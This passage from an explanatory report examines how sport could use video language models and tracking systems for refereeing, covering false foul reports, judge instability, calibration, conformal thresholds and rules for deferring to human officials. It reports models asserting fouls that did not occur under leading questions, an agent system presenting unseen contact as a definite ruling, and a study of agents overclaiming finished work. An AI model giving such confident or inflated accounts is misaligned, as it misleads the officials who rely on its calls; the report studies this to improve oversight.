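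A second set of clips, 20 from each sport, contained no foul. The table shows how often two models wrongly reported a foul or a penalty in these clips, even though every question offered a correct negative answer.

| Question | Gemini-3-Flash, neutral wording | Gemini-3-Flash, suggestive wording | Qwen3-VL-8B, neutral wording | Qwen3-VL-8B, suggestive wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a foul? | 37.7% | not tested | 12.7% | not tested |
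| Which foul was it? | 63.6% | 76.8% | 41.6% | 60.4% |
| Which penalty applies? | 57.7% | 76.8% | 56.5% | 74.9% |

Suggestive wording made both models worse, but so did merely asking which foul it was instead of whether there was one. In a challenge system, the request comes from a team that wants a particular answer. The designer should therefore write the question in advance and keep the challenger's wording out of it.

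The table also changes which model looks more useful. Gemini-3-Flash answered "yes" on 74.2% of the main clips and 37.7% of the clips without a foul, so its "yes" was about twice as common when there was a foul. For Qwen3-VL-8B the figures were 50.8% and 12.7%, a ratio of four. If half the incidents sent for review were fouls, a "yes" would be right about 66% of the time from Gemini and 80% from Qwen, even though Qwen's overall accuracy was only 47.1%. (This assumes that all the main clips showed fouls and that "not sure" did not count as a false report.)

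Other work suggests that video models seldom use such an option. In *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026), three models given 129 questions about characters in long videos chose "I don't know" between 2.3% and 8.5% of the time. Adding a clearer option, "I cannot determine this from the video", raised the highest rate only to 11.6%. The model that used it most was still wrong on half of the questions it answered. The models were fairly small, and newer ones may abstain more readily.

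A model can also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to doubt. In the ConfidenceBench tests, most refusals on questions about the wording of books were about copyright. A designer should record refusals separately from "not sure" answers, since a refusal doesn't indicate whether the case is close.

### SoccerRef-Agents: a system that has to choose

*SoccerRef-Agents* (Meng, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides a football referee's work among several language-model agents. A video agent describes the incident and suggests a ruling. Other agents look up the laws of the game, compare the incident with 184 past cases, and consider the importance of the match. A chief referee agent reads their reports and makes the decision.

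On 600 foul clips with four possible rulings, the system was right 40.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% for GPT-4o alone, a difference of 15 clips. Without the agent that consults the laws, it did slightly better, at 42.5%. Xu and colleagues found something similar when they gave Gemini-3-Flash passages from the rulebooks. Its accuracy on questions about fouls and penalties fell from 55.9% to 53.9% with one retrieval method and to 51.0% with another. They suggest that when the video is ambiguous, giving the model a rule can lead it to interpret the footage to fit that rule. Quoting the right law is therefore weak evidence that the model interpreted the incident correctly.

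The system has no way to abstain. The agent that consults the laws reports a confidence, and past cases carry labels such as "highly controversial", but the chief agent is instructed to select one option. In one published example, the video agent reported that the frames did not clearly show contact, and the chief agent ruled "No Offence". The ruling matched the reference answer, but the system had treated a failure to see contact as a finding that there was none, without flagging the uncertainty. In effect, it applied a default ruling that no rule-maker had chosen.

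### Whistles and commentary

The models in RefereeBench scored much higher when given the original video file with sound instead of silent frames. Gemini-3-Flash rose from 60.6% to 76.5% overall, and from 74.2% to 96.8% on whether there was a foul. Qwen3-Omni gained slightly more overall, from 49.0% to 65.7%. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that refereeing depends on sound as well as sight.

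Sound can help, for instance when a ball brushes a bat, but a broadcast soundtrack also contains the referee's whistle and the commentators' opinions. Xu and colleagues found their clips by searching transcripts of commentary for words such as "foul" and "penalty", so a commentator probably names the offence in many of them. They acknowledge that commentary and referees' gestures may act as shortcuts.

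A model that has learned to rely on the sound of the whistle would be confident whenever the referee was, even when the referee was wrong, so its agreement would add no evidence for the on-field decision it was supposed to check. A tester could measure how much a model relies on such cues by removing the commentary, then the whistle, and cutting the clip before the referee signals. If accuracy falls back to the level the model reaches on silent frames, the extra accuracy came from cues given by the officials and broadcasters.

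### Ten runs on one incident

Suppose a designer runs a model ten times on the same tackle and gets "foul" six times and "no foul" four times. The model's answer is unstable on this incident, which is a good reason not to base the call on a single run.

If a model answers "foul" in six of ten runs, that does not show that the probability of a foul is 60%. Ten runs are too few to estimate precisely even how often the model would answer "foul" over thousands of runs, since the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 26% to 88%. A model equally likely to give either answer would produce a split of 6–4 or wider in about three out of four sets of ten runs.

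More runs would narrow that range, but the rate also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. If a model's one-word answer is "foul" with probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T the probability becomes

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

For the same tackle, a model that answers "foul" 60% of the time at temperature 1 would do so 69% of the time at 0.5 and 98% of the time at 0.1, the setting used in RefereeBench.

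The runs also make the same mistakes. Xu and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash one frame per second, and a trip can easily happen between two frames. All ten runs would then miss it, so even a 10–0 vote could be wrong. Agreement among ten referees watching from different places would be much better evidence.

To turn the split into a probability, the designer needs past incidents with known rulings. Suppose the model had split 6–4 in favour of a foul on 200 of them, and a panel of referees had ruled 70 of those to be fouls. A 6–4 split would then mean a 35% chance of a foul for this model with this wording and temperature. A figure this low is quite possible if the model reports too many fouls.

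Published figures on how consistently models judge the same case vary widely. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority, though about a third of the tasks produced no disagreement and one reached 56%. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time, and on the less stable tasks even 50 runs were not enough. Rewording the instructions changed the majority in 5 of 20 comparisons. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, was steadier on a different task in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). It judged whether software agents had admitted leaving work unfinished, and gave the same verdict in all eight runs on 91.1% of 774 cases.

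Repetition multiplies the computation by the number of runs, but the delay need not grow as fast if there is enough computing power to do the runs in parallel. A designer could start with three runs and continue only if they disagree, though this will miss some unstable cases. For example, a model that answers "foul" 60% of the time gives three matching answers 28% of the time.

### Swapping the order

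Some models judge a contest by comparing two performances, such as two halfpipe runs or two debate speeches. The order in which the model receives them can change the winner. Running the model twice, once in each order, reveals uncertainty that repeating the same order would miss.

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open models with the randomness turned off. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed no verdicts, but swapping the order changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the model. Yagubyan varied the order between runs, so some of the disagreement in that study may come from order rather than chance.

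Norman and colleagues found the same combination of repeatability and bias in larger tests. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent from run to run, yet its choices favoured one position by 19 percentage points over an even split. The bias was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4. The direction of the bias can also change. GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the first answer in Yagubyan's tests, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it chose the second position both times in 83% of the cases where order mattered. A correction based on one kind of contest could therefore worsen the bias in another.

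If the model gives a margin and not just a winner, a simple calculation from *AgentLens* (2026) separates the two effects. Let s(A,B) be the margin in favour of whoever comes first when A is shown before B. Then

contestant effect = (s(A,B) − s(B,A)) / 2

order effect = (s(A,B) + s(B,A)) / 2

Suppose A wins by 3 points when shown first, and B wins by 1 point when shown first. A is ahead by 1 point on merit, and being shown first is worth 2 points. Either run alone would give a misleading margin, and the second would also give the wrong winner.

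When the model gives only a winner, a designer can swap the order of the two entries and treat a changed verdict as a tie. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) supports this rule with comparisons of school texts that people had already rated. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 66% of the pairs with the closest ratings and 96% of those with the widest gaps. But Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 46% of the pairs with the widest gaps, so a changed verdict from that model often reflects bias rather than a close contest. The rule can also produce many ties, which would be awkward in a knockout competition. In *WARP* (2026), it turned 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's comparisons into ties.

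If a model gives the same verdict whichever order it sees a pair in, that is only modest evidence that the verdict is right. The models that Shaik and colleagues tested agreed with the reference answer on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the order made no difference to the verdict, and on about half of the pairs where it did.

When a model judges a single tackle, there are no two contestants to swap, but the answer options can still be reordered. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that rearranging the score options can shift a model's rating of a single item. RefereeBench's foul question always listed "yes" first, so a preference for the first option may explain some of the false reports of fouls. Repeating the question with "no" first would be an easy way to check.

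### When more than one ruling is defensible

So far, "right" has meant agreement with a reference ruling. But on some incidents, competent referees would accept either ruling. This is called rating indeterminacy. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish between making people pick one answer and letting them mark every answer they consider reasonable.

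Ten referees could split 6–4 on two tackles for different reasons. On the first, six are sure it was a foul and four are sure it was fair. On the second, all ten think either ruling is defensible, and six pick "foul" when they have to choose. To show that the referees disagree about the first tackle but agree that the second could go either way, the review would have to ask them whether either ruling is defensible, as well as which one they would pick.

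Whether an evaluation allows for several reasonable answers affects which model a sport would choose. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models on rating whether comments were toxic. The model that scored best against single forced answers performed 34% worse than the model they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. Rating toxicity differs from judging fouls, but both require applying a loosely worded standard.

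One proposal is to add a "Maybe" option for cases where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. A refereeing model would need this as well as an "I cannot tell from this video" option. Another camera angle may settle a case where the model could not see the contact, but if the contact is clear and the law allows either ruling, the case should go straight to an official with the authority to choose, because more footage will not settle it.

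## Checking that stated confidence matches results

Calibration is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and the share of its calls that are right. A tester can check it with only the system's calls, its stated confidence in each and the correct answers, so the same procedure works for a ball tracker and a language model that judges tackles.

The tester gathers calls with known answers and groups them by stated confidence, such as 50–60%, 60–70% and so on up to 100%. For each group, the tester works out the average stated confidence and the share of calls that were correct. A reliability plot shows average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct calls on the vertical axis, with one point for each group. If the system is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. For example, a system that made 1,000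 calls at 90% confidence and got 820 right is overconfident by 8 percentage points at that level. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that size, because it would rarely shift the share of correct calls by more than about 2 points.

The average confidence in a group of answers can differ a good deal from the middle of the group's range. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering by models from six labs, found that GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90–100%. Its average confidence was about 98%, but about 82% of its answers were right, a gap of 16 points. Measured from the middle of that range, 95%, the gap would have been only 13 points.

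### Good averages and bad close calls

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to a single number. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as the most common measure of calibration in deep learning. It is the average gap between confidence and results, weighted by the number of calls in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |share right in group g − average confidence in group g|

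Here n_g is the number of calls in the group and N is the total. Because most calls in sport are easy, this average can look excellent while the system is badly wrong about the close ones. The table gives an invented example with 10,000 line calls.

| Distance from the line | Calls | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 9,000 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0 points |
| Fairly close | 700 | 95% | 94% | 1 point |
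| Very close | 300 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

The ECE is less than 0.7 points. But if the system ruled whenever its confidence was at least 75%, the sport would expect about 60 wrong calls among the 300 very close ones and get 120. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group, is 20 points here and would reveal the problem. A tester can also report the calibration of calls near the threshold, since those are the calls the threshold is supposed to sort.

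The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and result that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used to compare models. If a system states confidence c on calls that are right with probability p, its expected score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

A lower score is better, and the second term is zero only when c equals p, so a system can't improve its score by exaggerating its confidence. However, the first term is usually much larger. For the system that was right on 82% of its 90% calls, the two terms are 0.148 and 0.006. A Brier score alone is therefore a poor measure of calibration, and is most useful for comparing two systems on the same calls. In the table, the score for all 10,000 calls is 0.013, but the very close calls alone score 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 that a coin toss with a stated confidence of 50% would get.

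Well-calibrated confidence can still be uninformative. A model that is right on 70% of fouls and always states 70% has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence does not help in choosing which incidents to send to an official. A second model might state 90% on half the incidents and 50% on the other half, and be right at those rates. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.17 instead of 0.21, and its confidence shows which half to review. AUROC measures this ability to rank. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random. In the study of open conjectures by Khaitan and colleagues, an overconfident model still had an AUROC of 0.714 on the 87 problems it attempted.

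### How many calls to review

The number of calls a tester needs depends on the share right, p, and on the margin of error, w, that the sport can accept. For 95% confidence it is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

Confirming 99% accuracy to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 reviewed calls, and confirming 90% to within 2 points takes about 860. If a tester reviews 300 calls and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that error rate would make no errors in 300 calls about 5% of the time.

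Official tests are often much smaller. An accuracy test under the ITF procedures can consist of 50 bounces, and a system that calls all of them correctly could still have an error rate of nearly 6% on similar bounces. For the two lower classifications, the test must include at least three shots within 25 mm of the edge at each of five places. With the minimum of 15 shots, a Silver system that called 12 correctly would meet the 80% standard exactly, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from 52% to 96%.

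Close calls are also scarce in a random sample. A review of 1,000 random calls from the system in the table would include only about 30 of the very close ones, and the estimated share of those that the system got right would be uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way. Reviewing all 300 would cut this to 5 or 6 points. The tester should therefore sample each confidence group separately, and weight the groups by their true size when calculating overall accuracy. Reviewing only the incidents that teams challenged would take less work, but those incidents are not typical, so the system's accuracy on them may not apply to the rest.

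These calculations assume that errors are independent, which they often are not. If a camera moves before a match, every call near one line may be wrong in the same direction, so a tester learns much less from 50 calls in that match than from one call in each of 50 matches. *Blind Spots* (2026), which tested language models on computer tasks, handled a similar problem by recalculating the calibration figures for each of 1,000 random samples of whole tasks, drawn with replacement. A tester in sport can do the same with whole matches and use the spread of the 1,000 results to get a more realistic margin of error.

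### Establishing the right answer

For a measured call, the correct answer should come from an instrument that is more accurate than the system under test and independent of it. In tennis, the ITF uses high-speed cameras for this. During checks at a tournament, the camera operator should have no direct contact with the operator of the line-calling system.

Checking a system against its own data cannot show whether its tracking is accurate. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026) reconstructed Korean ABS calls from the recorded flight of each pitch. The reconstruction matched 98.6% of the calls with batters' registered heights and 99.1% with the heights that the system actually used. It matched only 91.4% of human umpires' calls in 2022 and 91.6% in 2023. The reconstruction would repeat any error in a pitch's recorded position, so the ABS match rates, like the sharp strike boundary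 that Lee and colleagues found, are evidence only of consistency.

For fouls, the usual reference is a panel of officials, who should not know the model's answer or the on-field decision, since either could influence them. Even then, the panel's errors limit what a test can show. Suppose the right ruling is the one that most of a very large group of referees would give, and each panel member agrees with it 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority of a five-person panel will be right 94% of the time. A model that was right on 99% of incidents would then appear right on only about 93%, so no number of reviewed incidents could confirm the 99%. A larger panel would help, though less than this calculation suggests, because referees who watch the same misleading replay tend to make the same mistake.

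When the panel splits 3–2, treating the majority ruling as the truth hides the disagreement. The tester could instead compare the model's confidence with the votes. If the model gives "foul" a probability of 60% on a group of incidents, it is well calibrated when about 60% of the panel's votes on them are for a foul. Reporting split and unanimous incidents separately also helps. Dropping the split ones would make the model look better and remove many of the incidents for which the sport needs a threshold. If the panel considers either ruling defensible, neither should count as an error, and the tester should check whether the model flagged the incident.

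### How well current models do

The audit that found GPT-5.6-sol overconfident by 16 points found Anthropic's Fable 5 close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. A sport could not have predicted this from accuracy alone, since the most accurate model in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests was not the best calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better. None of these tests involved refereeing, so a sport would still have to test the model on fouls.

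Declining to answer is a separate skill. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested language models on questions that have no proper answer, for instance because essential information is missing. Results ranged from nearly perfect on questions that nobody can answer yet to almost no correct abstentions on MediQ, one of its datasets. Larger models did not abstain better. On one set of questions, about events after the models' training, the more accurate models were worse at abstaining. The models tested are now old, so their scores probably understate what current models can do.

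*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used the same benchmark for a model trained to answer "I don't know", with 8,220 questions, 44.7% of them unanswerable. Without answerable questions, a model could get a perfect score by declining every time. A tester should report both the share of unanswerable cases on which the model abstains and the share of its abstentions that are justified.

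Several of the benchmark's reasons for abstaining also apply to officiating. A clip lacks necessary information if a defender blocks the view of the contact. Asking which foul was committed in a fair tackle relies on a false premise, and the video models in RefereeBench often answered such questions as if there had been a foul. The decision is subjective when referees could reasonably call a tackle either way, and a model trained before a rule change may give an outdated answer. A test should include all of these cases, along with plenty of clear incidents.

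*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could recognize internally whether a question was solvable but failed to decline the unsolvable ones. If a designer has access to a model's internal activity, a detector trained on that activity might therefore catch cases that a "not sure" option misses.

### Correcting the confidence

If a system is consistently overconfident, a tester can correct its confidence without changing the system. Temperature scaling uses the same formula that describes how the temperature setting affects a model's choice of words, but applies it to the stated confidence after the model has answered. The confidence takes the place of p, and the tester chooses the T that best fits calls with known answers. For the system that was right on 82% of its 90% calls, T is about 1.45. The same correction turns 99% into 96% and 70% into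 64%. It leaves 50% unchanged, so it can't fix a model that reports too many fouls and gives a 50% chance of a foul to incidents of which only a third are fouls. Platt scaling can correct this because it also shifts all the probabilities towards one answer.

Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions than temperature scaling. It replaces each stated confidence with the share of calls that were right at that level, and pools neighbouring levels wherever the higher one was right less often. For example, a model might make 100 calls at each of four confidence levels, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and get 58, 66, 63 and 85 right. Because it was right less often at 80% than at 70%, the method pools those two levels and corrects both to 64.5%. This can correct an irregular pattern, but it needs more data than temperature scaling because it will fit chance variations when there are few calls at each level.

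When a call is based on a measurement, the designer can correct inaccurate confidence by revising the assumed measurement error. If calls 5 mm from the line carry a stated confidence of 90% but only 82% are right, the designer has probably assumed a standard deviation of 3.9 mm when it is really about 5.5 mm. Correcting that figure should make the stated confidence more accurate at every distance, unless the error is a systematic shift to one side.

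The tester should fit any correction on one batch of calls and check it on another. A correction can't separate right calls from wrong ones if the original confidence scores didn't. Temperature scaling, for instance, doesn't change how the calls rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Even a well-fitted correction to confidence scores does not guarantee an error rate on future cases. Conformal methods use past cases to choose a threshold that does, provided that future cases resemble the past ones.

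Suppose a tester has 99 tackles with known rulings and ranks them by the probability the model gave to the correct ruling. If the 90th highest probability is 30%, the system keeps every ruling to which the model gives at least 30% for each new tackle. A new tackle from the same population is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 100, so the correct ruling has at least a 90% chance of being kept. If the model gives "foul" 75% and "no foul" 25%, the system keeps only "foul" and makes that ruling, but at 60% and 40% it keeps both and abstains.

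The guarantee applies to all tackles, including those on which the system abstains by keeping both rulings and so cannot be wrong. The error rate among the tackles it does rule on can therefore be higher than the overall rate. If the system abstains on half the tackles and the correct ruling is missing for 10% of all tackles, those errors all fall in the half on which it ruled, and one in five of its rulings would be wrong.

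*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to set the confidence threshold that guarantees the accuracy of the rulings themselves. Language models chose the better of two texts, and a choice counted as correct if it matched that of the majority of human annotators. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with people on the cases the model rules on, and an accepted chance of missing it, such as 10%. The procedure starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts the errors above the threshold on a set of test cases, usually 500, and calculates the highest error rate that could plausibly have produced so few. It stops before this upper limit exceeds the permitted error rate. With these settings and 200 test cases above the threshold, the procedure allows 14 errors but not 15, so the model must be right on about 93% of those cases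 to guarantee 90% later.

Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each time randomly splitting the cases into test cases and new cases. The table shows how often each way of choosing the threshold met the target on the new cases.

| How the threshold was chosen | Summaries, 90% target: coverage | Target met | Chatbot answers, 85% target: coverage | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
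| GPT-4's own confidence, taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Lowest threshold that met the target on the test cases (GPT-4) | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Full procedure, with three models | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

In the second row, the threshold had no safety margin to allow for luck. It only just met the target on past cases and, as expected, fell short on new ones about half the time. Adding the margin reduced coverage only slightly, although the comparison is not exact because the full procedure also estimated confidence differently and passed cases from cheaper models to stronger ones.

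The full procedure estimated confidence by showing each model a few past choices from each of up to five annotators in turn and averaging the resulting probabilities. On one set of comparisons, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's ECE from 21.7 points to 9.5. Replacing the annotators' choices with random labels still reduced it to 11.3, so much of the gain there came from varying the examples and not from imitating particular people. On the summaries, the real choices made more difference, with an ECE of 3.9 points against 7.9 for random labels.

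The cases on which the procedure abstained were also harder for people. An average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on those cases, compared with 90.2% on the cases it ruled on. This is encouraging for fouls, where a sport would want the model to abstain on incidents that divide referees. The models are old, so the coverage figures are out of date, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model, and a better model would rule on more cases.

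A sport that wanted 99% accuracy with the same 10% chance of missing the target would need much more data. At least 230 test cases would have to lie above the threshold, with no errors among them. The guarantee also no longer holds if new cases differ from the test cases. Jung and colleagues tested the effect of such a difference by setting the threshold on answers from one group of chatbots and applying it to answers from another. The procedure still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, but the change was fairly mild because the type of question and the way people judged the answers stayed the same.

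### New venues, light and software

A new stadium can be a larger change for a tracking system, because the cameras stand in different places, the light is different, and a crew has surveyed the field afresh. The Korean league tested ABS at its stadiums after teams complained that the strike zone varied between them. Yonhap reported an average error of 4.5 mm horizontally and 4.4 mm vertically. The vertical error was 6.7 mm at Jamsil in Seoul, while Daegu and Gocheok, also in Seoul, shared the smallest, 2.5 mm. Gocheok also had the largest horizontal error, 5.8 mm.

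Differences this large would make a confidence based on the league average inaccurate at some parks. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the league-wide figure implies that a call on a pitch measured 5 mm inside the top of the zone has an 82% chance of being right, while the local figures imply 72% at Jamsil and 94% at Daegu. The system would be overconfident at Jamsil and underconfident at Daegu, yet a reliability plot that combined the two could look nearly perfect. Some of the variation may be chance, particularly if the league used few test pitches at each park. Average error sizes also do not show whether one park's zone is consistently higher than another's, which was the teams' complaint.

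In tennis, the ITF limits each approval to the conditions of the test. It evaluates systems separately on hard, grass and clay courts, and a system that has passed only indoors gets approval for indoor use only. On its application form, the ITF also asks vendors how temperature, humidity and light affect accuracy. Even after a system has passed, the ITF recommends testing it in each stadium before a tournament (*Bolt6 Completes Evaluation for Live Electronic Line-Calling Systems on Hard Courts*, 2023).

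New equipment can improve one measurement and leave another unchanged. The Hardball Times' *The Lurking Error in Statcast Pitch Data* compared baseball's camera-based tracking in 2015 and 2016 with the radar system that replaced it in 2017. The average error in pitch speed fell by about two-thirds, but errors in horizontal location were practically identical, so the more accurate speed readings would not have meant better calls at the edges of the plate.

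Reviewing ordinary calls is a slow way to detect such changes. If calls made at 90% confidence become only 82% accurate at one venue, a tester needs to review about 130 of them for an 80% chance of noticing. At five such calls per match, collecting them would take 26 matches. Test shots are much faster. If random errors have a standard deviation of 4 mm, the average of ten shots at one place is accurate to about 2.5 mm, so a 5 mm shift should be obvious. The tester needs to keep the direction of each error when averaging, so that a consistent shift is easy to tell from ordinary scatter.

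Between test shots, operators can watch for changes in quantities that should stay the same. A sudden rise in the share of low-confidence calls at one venue may indicate poor light or a blocked camera, but this check will not reveal a camera that has moved and now produces wrong calls with high confidence. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* compared the height of the ball 50 feet from the plate, near the release point, across seasons for the same pitcher and type of pitch. The height changed by at most 1.8 cm. This rules out a large drift in the tracking, but not one of a few millimetres, which would be enough to change close calls.

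Software updates need the same caution. A tennis vendor must normally give the ITF at least two weeks' notice before using a significant change at a tournament, along with evidence of how the change affects performance. The ITF can repeat all or part of the evaluation. A sport that rents a language model from a commercial provider may get no notice, but it can keep a private set of incidents with panel rulings and run the model on them at regular intervals and after every announced update. If the model's confidence no longer matches the rulings, the sport should stop using the old correction and threshold, and the tester should fit new ones.

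## Setting the threshold, or choosing to have none

Once a system's confidence matches how often it is right, the designer can decide how low that confidence may fall before the system stops ruling. The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong call is, how burdensome a referral is, and how often the person who receives the case gets it wrong, so 60% can be a better choice than 90%.

### Chow's rule

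In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it. In the simplest version, a wrong call costs 1, a right call costs nothing and a referral costs c. If the machine's chance of error on a case is e, a ruling costs e on average, so the system should abstain when

e > c

If abstaining carries a penalty of c and a wrong ruling carries a penalty of 1, a system choosing between two rulings should never abstain when c is 0.5 or more, because the more likely ruling is wrong at most half the time. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c at 0.2, which puts the threshold at 80% confidence.

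To choose c, a sport can decide how many referrals it would accept to prevent one wrong call. If it would accept 50, and the reviewer never makes a mistake, c is 0.02. AnalyiSport's *Semi-Automated Offside in the Premier League* puts the average VAR delay at 39 seconds since the league adopted the technology. At that average, 50 referrals would delay play by about 33 minutes in total.

### Adding the human's mistakes

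Chow's rule gives referral a fixed cost, whoever receives the case. Later research on "learning to defer" accounts for the reviewer's error rate. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), trained a classifier together with a rule for passing cases to an expert. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) explains that the best such rule defers whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) adds a separate cost for calling the expert. It also covers classifiers that nobody can retrain, which is usually the case when a sport has bought a tracking system.

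If the human is wrong with probability h, a referral costs c + h on average, and the system should refer the case when

e > c + h

The table applies this to a baseball tracker, with c set at 0.02. The tracker's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.16 inch, the middle estimate for ABS.

| Human's error rate on these pitches | Refer when the machine's chance of error exceeds | Uncertain band on each side of the edge |
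|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 0.24 inch |
| 10% | 12% | 0.19 inch |
| 20% | 22% | 0.12 inch |
| 30% | 32% | 0.075 inch |
| 40% | 42% | 0.03 inch |
| 48% or more | 50% | none |

The range of pitches a tracker should refer to a human depends on the reviewer's accuracy as well as the tracker's. The same tracker should refer pitches up to a quarter of an inch from the edge of the strike zone if the reviewer is very good, but the limit should be less than a tenth of an inch if the reviewer is wrong 30% of the time.

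The rule depends on the human's error rate on the cases the machine would refer, and an overall figure can be badly misleading. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* reports that MLB umpires got 92.83% of all ball-strike calls right in 2025. An error rate of 7% would justify a band of 0.21 inch. But FanGraphs' *Archive for Research* puts their accuracy at 82% in the "shadow zone" around the edges in the first weeks of that season, which would justify a band of 0.13 inch. Blum reported that ABS overturned 54% of the umpires' calls on the pitches that players challenged in 2026, and an error rate that high would justify no band at all.

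Even these figures cover many pitches that missed the edge by an inch or more. A better guide to the closest pitches is the hypothetical umpire whose random errors have a standard deviation of 0.9 inch. When ABS measures a pitch exactly on the edge, its ruling has a 50% chance of being wrong. The umpire's call has a 44% chance of being wrong, because the ball was probably slightly to one side and the umpire had some chance of seeing which. The umpire loses this advantage once ABS measures the pitch more than about 0.02 inch from the edge, so if the original call is the only human ruling available, the best band is too narrow to be worth having.

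Human accuracy also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) shows that the best rule compares the machine with the expert's reliability at the time of the case, not with a fixed average. FanGraphs reports that umpires were right on only 84.1% of calls in 2008, so a band based on that figure would be out of date now. The band should widen if reviewers improve and shrink if they lose practice because a machine makes most of their calls.

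Setting the band slightly wrong does little harm. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that the expected loss from choosing the wrong one of two judges is proportional to the difference between their chances of error, after allowing for the burden of asking the second. Suppose the system rules on a pitch 0.2 inch from the edge when it should have sent it to the reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time. The system's chance of error is about 10.6%, compared with 7% for referral once the burden of asking is added to the reviewer's 5%. The expected loss from the mistake is therefore less than 4% of the loss from a wrong call.

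### Coverage and the errors that move elsewhere

A designer who can't put a figure on c can compare thresholds with a risk-coverage curve. Using past calls with known answers, the designer plots coverage against risk, the share of the system's rulings that are wrong, at each confidence threshold. Chow described the same tradeoff in terms of error and rejection rates. If confidence is informative, risk falls as the threshold rises and the system gives up its least confident calls. If the curve is flat, the system is giving up right and wrong calls at the same rate, so a higher threshold will not make its remaining rulings more accurate.

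The table gives an example of 100 pitches that the same tracker measures as spread evenly within an inch of the edge. The last two columns include the reviewer's mistakes on the pitches the tracker refers.

| Band on each side | Coverage | Share of machine rulings that are wrong | Total wrong calls, reviewer wrong 5% of the time | Total wrong calls, reviewer wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
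| None | 100% | 6.4% | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.075 inch | 92.5% | 3.6% | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 0.24 inch | 76% | 0.6% | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| 0.33 inch | 67% | 0.2% | 1.8 | 10.0 |

A risk-coverage curve shows only the second and third columns, and on those figures a wider band always looks better. With a band of 0.24 inch and the weaker reviewer, a vendor could truthfully advertise 99.4% accuracy on the pitches its system ruled on, while the sport made more mistakes than it would with no band. A sport should therefore ask for the error rate of the whole procedure, including the referred cases.

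### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far, both kinds of wrong call have cost the same. Sending a player off by mistake is probably worse than failing to send one off, because the team must play the rest of the match a player short. Let p be the probability that the tackle deserved a red card, a the cost of a wrong red card, b the cost of a missed one, and R the expected cost of a referral, including the reviewer's mistakes. The system should then

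- rule "red card" if p > 1 − R/a
- rule "no red card" if p < R/b
- refer the case otherwise.

Suppose we rate the harm of a wrong red card at 3, a missed one at 1 and a referral at 0.3. The system should give the card only when the probability that it is deserved is above 90%, decide against it below 30%, and refer everything in between. If we rated both mistakes at 1, the upper limit would be 70%.

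Separate thresholds can also help when the probabilities are inaccurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff then, and proposes a different threshold for each class. If a video model reports too many fouls, the designer could require more confidence for "foul" than for "no foul". Correcting the probabilities would be cleaner, but separate thresholds are a reasonable fallback when there is too little data to correct them reliably.

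### When reviewers have limited time

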